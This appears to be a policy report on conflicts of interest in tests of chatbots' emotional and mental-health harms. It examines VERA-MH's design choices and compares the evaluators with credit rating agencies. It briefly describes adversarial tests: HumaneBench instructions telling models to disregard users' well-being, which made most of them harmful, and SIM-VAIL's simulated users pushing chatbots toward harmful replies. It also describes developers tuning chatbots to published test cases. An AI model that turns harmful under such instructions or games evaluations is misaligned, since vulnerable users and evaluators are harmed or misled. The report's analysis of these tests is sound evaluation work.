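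Alarming results help Gray Swan sell protection. Its sales page, *AI Agents That Do What They're Told*, warns businesses that "Autonomy without governance is just risk you haven't measured yet." Gray Swan markets this protection to businesses that use the models, whereas mpathic sells its advice to the developers. A business might buy protection whichever model it uses, so Gray Swan gains when all models look risky and has less to gain from changing how they rank. A reader might therefore trust its comparisons between models more than its overall level of alarm, unless one of the rated developers is also a large customer.

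### Common Sense Media and OpenAI

Common Sense Media has rated films, games and other media for more than 20 years. In May 2026 it launched the Youth AI Safety Institute, which tests AI products and has a budget of $20 million a year. Common Sense Media's *We're crash-testing AI* lists the Institute's funders, which are mostly foundations and wealthy individuals but include Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation. The Institute states there that "Some of our funders make AI products that we test" and that it keeps complete editorial independence. A quotation directly below, from Wojciech Zaremba of the OpenAI Foundation, supports independent evaluation.

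The Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site critical of the company, reports that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. A grant from the Foundation is therefore close to a grant from the company. The Institute lists its funders without amounts, so readers cannot tell from the list whether a donor gives 2% of its budget, which it could easily survive losing, or half, which it could not.

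Its parent organisation, Common Sense Media, has been OpenAI's partner, opponent and political ally within two years. In January 2024 the two agreed to work together, according to THE Journal's *Common Sense Media to Collaborate with OpenAI on AI Guidelines and Education* (2024). In 2025 OpenAI's lobbyists fought a California chatbot bill that Common Sense Media co-sponsored, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. Each organisation then proposed its own ballot measure. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from using some AI systems.

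On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their two measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said that it had written the new measure and welcomed OpenAI's "full support". According to a copy of the Wikipedia entry *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, OpenAI was the campaign committee's only funder as of April 2026 and had pledged $10 million. Common Sense Media had a conflict of interest even if it received none of this money, because it wanted the measure to pass and a harsh rating of ChatGPT might have led OpenAI to withdraw its support and funding.

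Under the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act*, AI companies would have paid for a yearly independent audit of child safety, and California's attorney general would have written rules on auditors' conflicts of interest. Auditors would not have had to hold a particular licence or be a particular type of organisation, so a nonprofit such as Common Sense Media might have qualified to carry out the audits its own measure required.

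The measure required companies to assess risks of "severe harm", which it defined narrowly as significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. Separate provisions covered emotional dependence. In March 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and other groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, which EPIC (2026) described as protecting the company rather than children. One critic told LAist that stronger rules would be difficult to pass because later changes would need the support of two-thirds of the legislature. California lawmakers later adopted an audit requirement of their own.

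The alliance does not seem to have won OpenAI a good rating. In November 2025, before the merger, Common Sense Media rated mental health support from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI an "unacceptable" risk for teenagers. In October 2026, after the merger and the Foundation's grant, it gave the same rating to ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra safeguards that OpenAI had launched in August. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that the product failed on three of the five severe harms that the evaluators treat as red lines. According to the headline of Fried's *Not safe for kids* (2026), the group urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT altogether. OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work.

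Among these organisations, this is the best evidence that an evaluator can take a company's money and still fail its product. But Common Sense Media also has reasons to be harsh. Its main audience is parents, and it campaigns for stricter laws, which alarming ratings help justify. In *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026), Bruce Reed, who leads the Institute, said it will not do advocacy, though the wider organisation will. He also said that companies have no say in the tests, the results or what the Institute publishes, and that "we get yelled at all the time" by the companies it rates.

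A pattern of funders getting better ratings than other companies would be more worrying than any single rating. Hendrix lists Claude, made by the funder Anthropic, as a "moderate" risk, the mildest verdict given. But Claude had been among the products rated "unacceptable" for mental health support, and ChatGPT-5 was rated a "high" risk although the OpenAI Foundation is also a funder. Google is not on the Youth AI Safety Institute's list of funders. Its product for schools was also rated a "high" risk, and the Institute rated its AI search features "unacceptable". These ratings do not suggest favouritism, but there are too few of them to rule it out, and they cover different products and uses.

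### University tests and their funders

University researchers often have no product to sell, but they still need funding. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* names Google.org, Google's charitable arm, as a supporter. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, supported the workshop where the project began in October 2025. ImpactBench rates ten models, and if one of them is Google's, a rated company's charity has helped pay for the test. The researchers' jobs presumably do not depend on another Google grant, so this is a weaker tie than mpathic's.

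ImpactBench also makes bias easier to find, because readers can trace any score back to the full conversations behind it and disagree with the verdict. The researchers do not name a best model, so a favoured developer could not advertise first place. Like most academics, they do have an interest in being influential. They mention, for instance, that their earlier research helped inspire a California law on companion chatbots.

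A university affiliation is not enough to show that a test is independent. Two of the VERA-MH researchers, for instance, also list posts at Yale and Berkeley. The same experts also appear in several projects. Building Humane Technology and its founder, Erika Anderson, helped contribute benchmarks to ImpactBench. So did Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who also sits on the Youth AI Safety Institute's board of advisors. This overlap is not improper in a small field, but it means that two tests may agree partly because the same people shaped both, so a regulator should not count every agreement as separate confirmation.

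### The case for letting companies write the tests

Clinicians who treat suicidal patients know more than most software engineers about what a safe reply looks like. The MIT Media Lab researchers observe that clinicians often lack the technical means to build a benchmark, and that people with technical skills often lack the clinical knowledge. A company that employs both can build a benchmark sooner. ImpactBench instead lets clinicians propose what to measure, and the researchers build the test.

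Companies can also need a test before they want to advertise one. April Koh, the chief executive of Spring Health, said the lack of a benchmark had been an early barrier to developing AI on the company's platform. Digital Health Insights similarly reported that regulators offered little guidance, leaving employers and health systems to check vendors' claims themselves. Without a test from a company with a conflict of interest, many of these buyers would probably have had none.

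Companies that treat patients or run chatbots have another advantage, because they can hold records of real conversations. Simulated users only approximate people in distress. Belli and colleagues designed VERA-MH so that its AI judge can mark both real and simulated conversations, but a university team could test real ones only if a company shared its data. The published results and the validation study have so far relied on simulated conversations. Access to real conversations is a good reason to involve such companies in future tests, but it has contributed little to VERA-MH so far.

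The companies' strongest reply to suspicion is that they publish their tests openly. In May 2026, Belli and colleagues estimated that running VERA-MH on one developer's model cost about $220, which a rival, a journalist or a regulator could easily afford. Anyone who distrusts Spring Health's results for ChatGPT or Claude can therefore repeat the test. The company's score for its own AI, Guide, is much harder to check. Spring Health offered Guide only to selected customers at launch, so an outsider would need the company's cooperation to test it.

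## Why emotional-harm tests leave room for judgement, and how to narrow it

Anyone can rerun VERA-MH for a few hundred dollars, but a rerun repeats every choice Spring Health made when it designed the test. The company had to decide which harms to look for, how the simulated users would behave, how long they would talk, which replies to count as dangerous, and how to turn about two thousand grades into a result. Clinicians could reasonably disagree about all of these choices, so a vendor could settle each one in favour of its own product without making a false statement.

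VERA-MH is a useful example because its designers have published a lot about how it works. Nothing suggests that they made their design choices to help their own product.

### VERA-MH from start to finish

Spring Health had to choose which harm to test first, and it started with suicide risk because mistakes there can do the most damage. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) left psychosis and harm to others for possible later versions. This is a sensible place to start, but it favours products that respond well in a crisis, however they behave at other times. The scoring guide penalises a chatbot for encouraging people to rely on it instead of on human help, but only in conversations where the AI judge finds some risk of suicide. If the judge finds none, it marks the conversation "not relevant" and stops, so a chatbot could encourage a lonely user who is not suicidal to depend on it and lose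 no points.

Evaluators also have to choose the simulated users. Belli and colleagues describe 100 personas, of which 30 have a high risk of suicide, 30 a medium risk, 30 a low risk and 10 none. The team assigned other traits, such as age and social isolation, at random. Language models then suggested biographical details and sample phrases, and clinicians checked them. The mix of personas can affect the result because chatbots tend to handle explicit talk of suicide better than hints. If a vendor's product responds well to plain statements but misses hints, the vendor can include more personas who speak plainly to raise its score.

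The mix can also shift by accident. Bentley and colleagues asked clinicians to read conversations from an earlier version of the test, which had only ten personas. The clinicians' view of how openly the user disclosed distress matched the designers' intention in 36.5% of ratings. Their view of the user's suicide risk matched in 71.6%, and in most of the other cases they saw less risk than intended. How realistically the users communicated also depended on which language model played them. On a five-point scale, Gemini 3 averaged 3.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 2.5.

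Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per persona, each with a maximum of 30 turns. A short limit favours a chatbot that starts well and gets worse. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on in their test, SIM-VAIL, which also uses simulated users. Real conversations can be far longer than either test allows. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, cites a 16-year-old who died by suicide after sending ChatGPT more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts over several months. He also describes a 40-turn evaluation that OpenAI published in October 2025. In that evaluation, the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as conversations got longer, while the October version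 stayed more stable.

VERA-MH also starts every conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so it cannot show how a companion chatbot uses what it remembers. The designers instructed the simulated users to leave once they stopped getting anything useful, and many left in apparent frustration. Real people do this too, but it gives an irritating chatbot fewer turns in which to make a dangerous mistake or recover from one.

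The scoring guide divides good behaviour into five parts: noticing possible risk, asking about it, guiding the user to human help, keeping the conversation supportive, and respecting the limits of an AI. For each part, the AI judge gives one of four grades. The best is "best practice" and the worst is "high potential for harm". Between them is "suboptimal", for flawed behaviour that is unlikely to hurt anyone, and the judge uses "not relevant" when the part does not apply to the conversation. It reaches these grades by answering up to 35 questions, nearly all of them yes-or-no. Within each part, questions about the most serious failures come first, and the first failure the judge finds determines the grade.

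A single line in the guide can therefore have a large effect on a chatbot's score. In Bentley and colleagues' study, one AI judge gave half of the 90 conversations the worst grade on asking about risk, because the chatbot never checked whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. A company that knew this could raise a large part of its chatbot's score by adding one question to the chatbot's instructions. The question is probably good practice, so users might benefit too, but the higher score would be weak evidence that the chatbot had improved at anything else.

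The guide also changes over time. Weilnhammer and colleagues list the five parts of the 2025 version under names such as "Probes risk" and "Takes appropriate actions", which later became "Confirms Risk" and "Guides to Human Care". Belli and colleagues expect more revisions as clinical opinion develops. Revision is reasonable in a new field, but scores from different versions may not be comparable. Mathew does not say which version was used for either of Spring Health's scores for its own AI.

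### How far clinicians and the AI judge agreed

An AI judge is only useful if it grades conversations roughly as a clinician would. To check this, Bentley and colleagues simulated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Six clinicians employed by Spring Health rated them, three per conversation, without knowing which chatbot they were reading. The researchers measured the clinicians' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The clinicians reached 0.77, above the 0.70 the researchers had set as the minimum for reliable agreement.

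Even so, all three clinicians gave the same grade only about 75% of the time. When two of them differed, they most often split between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. The researchers attribute some of this to the guide's structure, because different answers to a single question can produce opposite grades. Disagreement was especially common, at 34%, over whether the chatbot had properly guided the user to human help.

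A vendor also chooses the raters and how to train them. Here, all six raters trained on Spring Health's guide and received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. Training makes raters more consistent, but they also learn the vendor's view of what a good reply is.

The AI judge, GPT-4o in the main analysis, reached an alpha of 0.81 against the clinicians' majority view. A majority of three is steadier than any one person, so this score does not mean the judge was better than a clinician. When the researchers added the judge to the clinicians as another rater, overall agreement was 0.76, almost the same as without it.

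Bentley and colleagues also tried three other judges, and all agreed with the clinicians about equally well (0.77 to 0.82). Depending on the model, the judge missed 15% to 23% of the cases that a majority of the clinicians had graded "high potential for harm". The judges also differed in where they were strict. GPT-4o was more often harsher than the clinicians about guiding users to human help, and more often gentler about respecting the limits of an AI. A vendor whose product was weak on those limits could gain by choosing GPT-4o, and it would look like a technical choice. Running the same judge again would not reveal this leniency, since each model gave nearly identical grades every time.

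A language model may also favour replies written by itself or by a model from the same company. Bentley and colleagues found mixed evidence for this when GPT-4o judged GPT-4o. They recommend that no model be the only judge of its own family, and that testers consider combining grades from several judges.

### Turning grades into a single score

Belli and colleagues report 20 percentages for each chatbot, one for each combination of the five parts and four grades, instead of one overall score. They concede that this makes comparison difficult, but they cite Goodhart's law as a danger of using a single figure, since a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Spring Health nevertheless advertises a score of 82, and Mathew does not explain how the company got from the grades to that number.

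How ratings are converted into a score can decide which product wins. Suppose one chatbot is rated "best practice" in 50% of conversations, "suboptimal" in 20% and "high potential for harm" in 30%. A second gets 30%, 60% and 10%. If best practice is worth one point, suboptimal half a point and high potential for harm nothing, both score 60 out of 100. If suboptimal is worth a quarter of a point, the first chatbot wins by 55 to 45. If it is worth three-quarters, the second wins by 75 to 65. A vendor could defend either value, because the lower one gives more weight to achieving best practice and the higher one to avoiding harm.

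Belli and colleagues leave out conversations graded "not relevant" when they calculate the other percentages, because a chatbot's score should not rise or fall over a conversation in which nobody was at risk. But the AI judge decides whether anybody was at risk. If a user hints at suicide and both the chatbot and the judge miss the hint, the chatbot's failure is not counted in the results.

Chance also affects scores. Spring Health's score rose by six points after the company revised its product, but without a margin of error, a reader cannot tell how much of the rise came from the revision. If a score were simply the percentage of 200 separate conversations that a chatbot handled well, and the true score were about 80, two runs of an unchanged chatbot would differ by six points or more about one time in seven. The real score presumably draws on several grades for each conversation, which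 may make it steadier.

The room for judgement grows once a rating covers more than one harm. Suppose chatbot A scores 90 on crisis response and 60 on avoiding dependence, while chatbot B scores 70 and 85. The overall score is a weighted average:

overall score = w × crisis score + (1 − w) × dependence score

where w is the weight on crisis response.

| Weight on crisis response : dependence | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Leader |
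|---|---|---|---|
| 70:30 | 81 | 74.5 | A |
| 50:50 | 75 | 77.5 | B |
| 30:70 | 69 | 80.5 | B |

The two chatbots tie when crisis response has a weight of about 56%. Only the weights change between the rows of the table. A clinician in an emergency department might choose the weights in the first row, and one who treats isolated teenagers might choose those in the last. A vendor that already knows the scores can pick whichever weights suit it and find a respectable clinical argument for them.

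### How other tests compare

Three other tests of emotional harm made quite different choices.

| Test | Design | Models tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH (May 2026) | 100 simulated adults, two conversations each, up to 30 turns, graded by an AI judge | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4 in the main experiment | 20 percentages for each model |
| mPACT (May 2026) | 300 suicide role plays of 10 to 15 turns, designed by 50 clinicians, plus tests on eating disorders and misinformation | Six, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on suicide risk |
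| HumaneBench (2025) | Measures protection of well-being, including when instructions tell the model to disregard it | 15 | More than two-thirds became actively harmful under those instructions |
| SIM-VAIL (2026) | 30 types of vulnerable user, up to ten exchanges per conversation, scored by an AI judge | Nine, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least concerning behaviour and Grok 4 the most |

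The results are not interchangeable, because each test challenges a chatbot in a different way. HumaneBench's harshest condition measures whether a model resists an instruction to treat people badly. This matters if a company might give such an instruction, but it tells us less about a well-run product. mPACT's role plays are closer to ordinary use. Its eating-disorder test, Axios reports, includes users who present their behaviour as dieting, discipline or fitness, so a chatbot has to recognise a problem the user has not named.

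The results also go out of date quickly. By December 2026, the leading developers had released newer models than any in the table. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that newer models generally behaved better than older ones from the same developer, except for Grok. A rating from early 2026 may therefore understate how well a company's current chatbot behaves, but a new test is needed to confirm this.

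SIM-VAIL is the most demanding of these tests in one respect, because its simulated users try to draw out a bad reply. The researchers combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as winning approval for a risky plan or making the chatbot a main source of emotional support. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times on each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. A conversation ended after ten exchanges, or sooner if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed. Because the simulated users were trying to make the chatbots fail, the University of Oxford warns against treating the results as estimates of how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

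In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and Claude models served as the judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored best, averaging 1.02 on a scale from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10 (clearly harmful behaviour). To check for favouritism, the researchers retested it with OpenAI's GPT-5 as both user and judge. Its score rose to 1.9, still better than the 3.02 of the runner-up, GPT-5. Their conclusion that this rules out favouritism as an explanation for Claude's lead is too strong, because the 3.02 came from the original experiment, and GPT-5 might also have scored differently with the new user and judge. They also had GPT-5.2 rescore all the original conversations, and its overall risk scores correlated with the Claude judge's at 0.91. mPACT, which uses a different method, also placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 first on suicide risk, which makes the result more believable.

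Clinicians agreed with one another much less about SIM-VAIL's conversations than about VERA-MH's. In a study that Microsoft's AI division funded, and whose senior researcher works there, 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of single exchanges. The correlation was 0.41 between two clinicians who rated the same exchange and 0.49 between a clinician and the AI judge. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge was at least as reliable as another clinician, which is true, but agreement between these clinicians is a low standard.

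These figures are not directly comparable with VERA-MH's, because the statistics differ and the VERA-MH clinicians rated whole conversations. The difference in training probably matters too, because the VERA-MH clinicians followed a 30-item form that left them fewer contested questions to settle themselves. A detailed guide can help raters agree, but the vendor still decides which answers they will agree on.

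SIM-VAIL also gives a reason to be careful with weights. Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that making a chatbot more empathetic might reduce openly harmful replies but increase emotional dependence. Their experiment did not measure this trade-off, but a statistical analysis of 13 risk scores makes it plausible. About 62% of the variation lay along a single scale from good to bad, so a chatbot that did badly on one harm usually did badly on others. A further 8.5% separated harms within the relationship, such as dependence and avoidance, from open ones, such as stigma and harm to other people. The trade-off is therefore probably small compared with the gap between a safe chatbot and an unsafe one, but it could decide the ranking among the best chatbots, which differ little on the main scale.

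### Transcripts are scored, but harm happens to people

All four tests evaluate what a chatbot writes, but emotional harm happens to the person who reads it. Few researchers have checked whether people who use high-scoring chatbots do any better. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge this validity gap, writing that they do not yet know whether VERA-MH's results carry over to real conversations and outcomes.

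Morrin, a psychiatry researcher at King's College London, argues that no one can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Two people can write similar messages while one is calm and the other is close to collapse, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. Harm can also occur when every reply is safe, kind and accurate. For example, a user may sleep less, see fewer friends and find it harder to stop talking to the chatbot.

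Some chatbots end the discussion as soon as a user mentions suicide. An evaluator could score this well under one guide because the chatbot gave no dangerous information, and badly under another because it abandoned someone in distress. Morrin cites evidence that patients who leave therapy early tend to do worse, and that an unplanned disconnection from a crisis line can interrupt efforts to calm the caller. He accepts that this does not prove any particular chatbot rule harmful. Until somebody studies how ending the discussion affects users, a vendor can choose the grade that favours its own product without anyone being able to show that the choice was wrong.

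Morrin proposes two ways to close the gap. In short experiments, people would talk to a chatbot and then report how certain they felt about their beliefs, whether they would consider contrary evidence and how much they wanted to continue. Researchers could then track their sleep and behaviour. He also wants clinicians to report suspected cases of harm and consenting patients to donate their transcripts. Researchers could link these to health records, including records of hospital admissions and self-harm.

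Both would take time, though the experiments could be fairly quick. But a change in mood after one conversation only roughly indicates what happens over months. Health records cover the outcomes that matter most, but people who confide in chatbots may already be more unwell than others, so researchers would need to compare users with similar histories. The records are also extremely sensitive, and Morrin calls for strict limits on access. If a vendor collected such data from its own patients, it would control the evidence that could discredit its test.

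### Ways to narrow the room for judgement

The simplest safeguard is to publish the scoring plan before anyone runs the test, as medical researchers register a trial before it begins. For VERA-MH, the plan would name the version of the guide, the models that play the users and judge the conversations, the number of runs, the treatment of "not relevant" grades and the formula for any overall score. A vendor could not then try several judges or sets of weights and report the combination that gave its product the best score. Belli and colleagues already recommend standard settings, which makes departures easier to notice.

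A plan has to allow for unexpected changes, which should be reported. Belli and colleagues reported that they had to raise a limit on the length of GPT-5 models' output, because under the default setting the models used up their allowance on internal reasoning and returned no answer. But a fixed plan only prevents choices made after the results are known. A vendor that knows its product well, or has tested it privately, can still write a plan that suits the product.

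Hiding the model's name from the raters prevents a different problem. People may read the same reply more generously if they think it comes from their employer's product. Bentley and colleagues hid the name, which is easy to do. But chatbots have recognisable styles. In Belli and colleagues' data, the average reply from Grok 3 was three times as long as that from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The clinicians in the validation study also rated between 10 and 20 conversations with the same chatbot at a time, which gave them a chance to learn its style. An AI judge might respond to the style of its own model family without seeing a name.

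Blinding raters would be even harder for a vendor's own product. If a therapy company's chatbot offers to connect the user with one of the company's clinicians, all of the company's raters will know which product it is. An editor could remove such offers, but they may be part of what makes the reply safe. Blinding also doesn't correct a biased scoring guide, since a fair rater who follows the guide will reproduce its bias.

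Secret test cases help because developers can train on published ones. VERA-MH's simulated users produce new conversations each time, so a developer can't simply memorise the right replies, but it can still tune a chatbot to the fixed personas. Morrin points out that fixed sets of prompts become less useful for testing a model once developers have trained it on them. If a chatbot scores 90 on the published cases and 70 on similar ones that its developer has never seen, the developer has probably trained it to do well on the published cases.

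Secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the test cases are fair or realistic. It can also worsen a conflict of interest, because a vendor that sells a chatbot and holds the secret cases can prepare its own product for them while its rivals cannot. An organisation with no product in the market would therefore have to keep them. The cases also become less secret with each use, since a model that runs on its developer's computers receives every test message there. One compromise is to publish each set after a fixed period and replace it with a new one, so that outsiders can check old results while current cases stay hidden.

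Publishing a test's scoring guide is less of a problem than publishing its cases. If the guide describes good care accurately, a developer who trains a chatbot to follow it is doing what the test's designers wanted, but the chatbot may still cause harm in ways the guide doesn't cover.

Releasing the transcripts lets readers check individual grades. Weilnhammer and colleagues have published SIM-VAIL's conversations in an online tool that shows how the risk developed from one exchange to the next. Bentley and colleagues released their simulated conversations and the clinicians' ratings. A reader who thinks a judge marked down a sensible reply can point to it, and rival vendors have good reason to look for such mistakes. But the transcripts don't show tests the vendor ran but never published, or types of user it never simulated. Few people will read 810 conversations, so a mild bias spread across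 many grades could escape notice. Developers can also train models on published transcripts, and vendors cannot release real users' conversations as freely as simulated ones.

An outside team could make fuller use of the transcripts by recruiting clinicians from several employers, hiding the models' names and grading the conversations again. Bentley and colleagues recommend using outside clinicians, and the team could work from the data they released without running new conversations. The released conversations do not include Spring Health's own AI, though, so its score would remain unchecked.

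The outside team will disagree with the vendor about some grades, because Spring Health's own clinicians were unanimous only about three-quarters of the time. The disagreements matter if the vendor's grades favour its own product. Suppose the outside team scores rival chatbots two points lower than the vendor does on average, but scores the vendor's own product ten points lower. The outside team may just be stricter by two points, but the vendor would have to explain the other eight.

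Such a comparison catches biased raters and a badly chosen AI judge, but it misses problems in whatever both teams share. If the outside clinicians use the vendor's scoring guide, they will also overlook dependence in a user who is not suicidal. If they use the vendor's transcripts, they will see only the users that the vendor chose to simulate. An outside team that writes its own personas and scoring guide can find these gaps, but it has to make the same kinds of choices as the vendor, so its own interests matter too.

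## Evidence from credit rating agencies

A credit rating is an agency's published opinion of how likely a borrower is to default, which means failing to pay a debt on time. The scale runs from AAA, the safest, down to D, and each step is a notch. Agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they began to charge issuers instead, just as cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying, as Becker and Milbourn note in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011). Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, according to Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*

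The agencies later began to sell advice too. In 1997 S&P started charging companies to tell them how a merger or share buyback might affect their ratings. In 2001 the head of Fitch, Robin Monro-Davies, warned that once an agency had guaranteed a company an AAA rating, it would be "more difficult to change your mind afterwards." Fitch launched a similar service the next year (Baghai and Becker, 2018, *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*). A 2009 US rule forbids agencies from rating securities they helped design, which some had done before the 2008 crisis.

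Credit ratings are useful for studying conflicts of interest because two or more agencies often rate the same borrower, and later defaults give some idea of which agency was right.

### Selling other services to rated firms

The closest parallel to an AI vendor that advises the companies it rates comes from India. Since 2010 the country's securities regulator has required rating agencies to disclose what share of their income from each client comes from services other than ratings, such as risk management and consulting. Baghai and Becker matched these disclosures to five agencies' ratings of 7,083 firms between 2010 and 2015, which produced 26,760 observations, each covering one firm, one agency and one year. Only 473 of the firms ever bought other services from an agency that rated them.

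Firms that bought other services had ratings about three notches higher than firms in the same industry that did not. But strong firms were much more likely to buy them. About 31% of AAA ratings went to firms that also bought services from the agency, compared with less than 1% of ratings below investment grade (lower than BBB-). Baghai and Becker therefore compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same firm in the same year. In simplified form, their model is:

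rating = b × client + firm-year effect + agency-year effect + error

The variable client is 1 if the firm bought other services from that agency that year and 0 otherwise. The firm-year effect removes anything about the firm that would affect every agency's rating, such as its debts. The agency-year effect removes differences in how strict the agencies were. The coefficient b is the number of extra notches that go with being a client. For example, suppose a firm buys advice from agency P, which rates it 0.5 notches higher than agency Q does. If P is usually 0.2 notches more generous than Q, then b is 0.3.

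Baghai and Becker estimated that buying other services from a rating agency raised a client's rating by about 0.3 notches on average, equivalent to a one-notch upgrade for three clients in ten. A simple comparison of firms that bought more and fewer services exaggerated the effect roughly tenfold, mainly because better firms bought more.

Consulting clients defaulted more often than other firms with the same rating. If their higher ratings were accurate because the agency knew them better than other agencies did, they should have defaulted no more often than those firms.

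| Firms | Average default rate within a year | Extra default rate for clients with the same rating |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.8% | About 1 percentage point |
| Investment grade | 1.3% | About 0.7 points |
| Below investment grade | 8.3% | About 12 points |

The last figure is very uncertain because it depends on fewer than 50 observations of clients. The result for all firms is firmer, and stayed at about one percentage point even when Baghai and Becker compared only firms with the same rating from the same agency in the same year.

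The defaults count against several innocent explanations. Sound firms might buy services to show an agency their hidden strengths, or the advice might make them safer, but in either case clients would not default more often than other firms with the same rating. Consulting might also give an agency extra information, but there is no reason for that information to be favourable on average.

The data cannot distinguish between the two remaining explanations. Agencies may be lenient with clients, or clients may learn from the advice how to score well on an agency's model without becoming safer. An AI evaluation vendor's clients could likewise learn to fix only what the vendor's scoring guide measures.

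Ratings also rose with the amount a client paid, though Baghai and Becker stress that there is no evidence of anyone buying a rating outright. They measured payments on a logarithmic scale, and their coefficients imply that a client paying the median fee would have had to raise it to roughly 20 million rupees (about $290,000) to gain a full notch. They calculate that a payment of 2.6 million rupees (about $38,000) went with a rating one notch higher, which looks much too low.

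The effect was larger where one notch could determine which investors were allowed to hold a bond. Indian rules let some insurers and funds hold only bonds rated at or above a cutoff, either AA- or BBB-. Baghai and Becker looked at firms whose ratings differed between agencies and that had been rated just below a cutoff by an agency they did not pay for advice. In this group, agencies gave their advisory clients about one extra notch. That estimate may be too high, because selecting firms that already have one low rating can exaggerate the gap. Still, if a law set a pass mark for chatbots, vendors would probably face the most pressure to raise the scores of products just below it.

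The overall estimate of 0.3 notches may understate the effect of commercial ties. Every agency in the study already charged issuers for ratings, so the estimate measures only the added effect of selling them other services. The agencies also knew they had to disclose these sales, and they ran their consulting through separate subsidiaries. However, the estimate comes from firms that used several agencies and bought services from only some of them, and such firms may care more than most about their ratings. Baghai and Becker also cite a study by Butler and Cornaggia that found no significant link between fees and ratings in a small sample of US bonds, perhaps too small to reveal one.

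### What happened when issuers began to pay

Between 1970 and 1974, Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings while S&P still charged investors. This difference allows a test of how charging issuers affects ratings, which the Indian study cannot isolate. In the full version of their study, published in 2012, Jiang and colleagues compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors were paying S&P, but rose after it switched to charging issuers and no longer differed from Moody's.

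Improved creditworthiness among borrowers cannot easily explain the rise in S&P's ratings, because it should have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that gave it a stronger conflict of interest, meaning those with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. If S&P had relaxed its standards generally in 1974 for some unrelated reason, its ratings of other bonds would have risen as well.

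The comparison is less informative about which ratings were more accurate. S&P's ratings may have been too strict before they rose to match Moody's, or too generous afterward. Baghai and Becker cite this study and a later one by Cornaggia and Cornaggia as evidence that ratings are more precise when investors pay for them.

Investors can also want inflated ratings. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) finds that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Fazeli suggests that this helps investors who want higher returns but must hold more capital against low-rated bonds. An employer that only needs to show it bought a rated chatbot could have a similar motive.

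### Mortgage securities and the 2008 crisis

The best-known failure of credit ratings involved bundles of mortgages. A bank would pool thousands of home loans and sell claims on the payments in slices. The top slice was paid first, so it could get an AAA rating even if many of the loans were risky. Collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) did the same with pools of other debts, often including slices of mortgage securities. How much the bank could earn depended largely on how big an AAA slice the rating agency allowed.

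Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. Over roughly the same period, the three largest agencies' combined annual revenue doubled to more than $6 billion. Most of the increase came from rating complex products, according to a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

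Mortgage defaults began to rise sharply in 2006, and the agencies then downgraded many of these securities. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010) reports that securities backed by home equity loans or first mortgages accounted for 64% of all downgrades of such complex products in 2007 and 2008. CDOs that held asset-backed securities accounted for 42% of the losses that financial institutions recorded worldwide. By October 2008, Citigroup had recorded $34.1 billion of losses on these CDOs.

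These numbers show that the ratings were badly wrong, but not why. Agencies that had honestly misjudged house prices would also have had to make many of these downgrades. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that agencies and financial institutions had too often let mathematical models replace judgement.

However, judgement did not necessarily make the ratings stricter. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 CDOs rated by one of the leading agencies. The agency frequently allowed a larger AAA slice than its main model implied. These adjustments were largest for the CDOs that had done worst in the model, and the usual factors could not easily explain them.

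The CDOs with large adjustments later had more severe downgrades than the rest. If analysts had made the adjustments because they correctly saw something the model missed, these CDOs should have held up about as well as the others. This is weaker evidence than the Indian defaults, because the agency itself decides whether to downgrade. The downgrades also don't show that fees were the reason for the adjustments.

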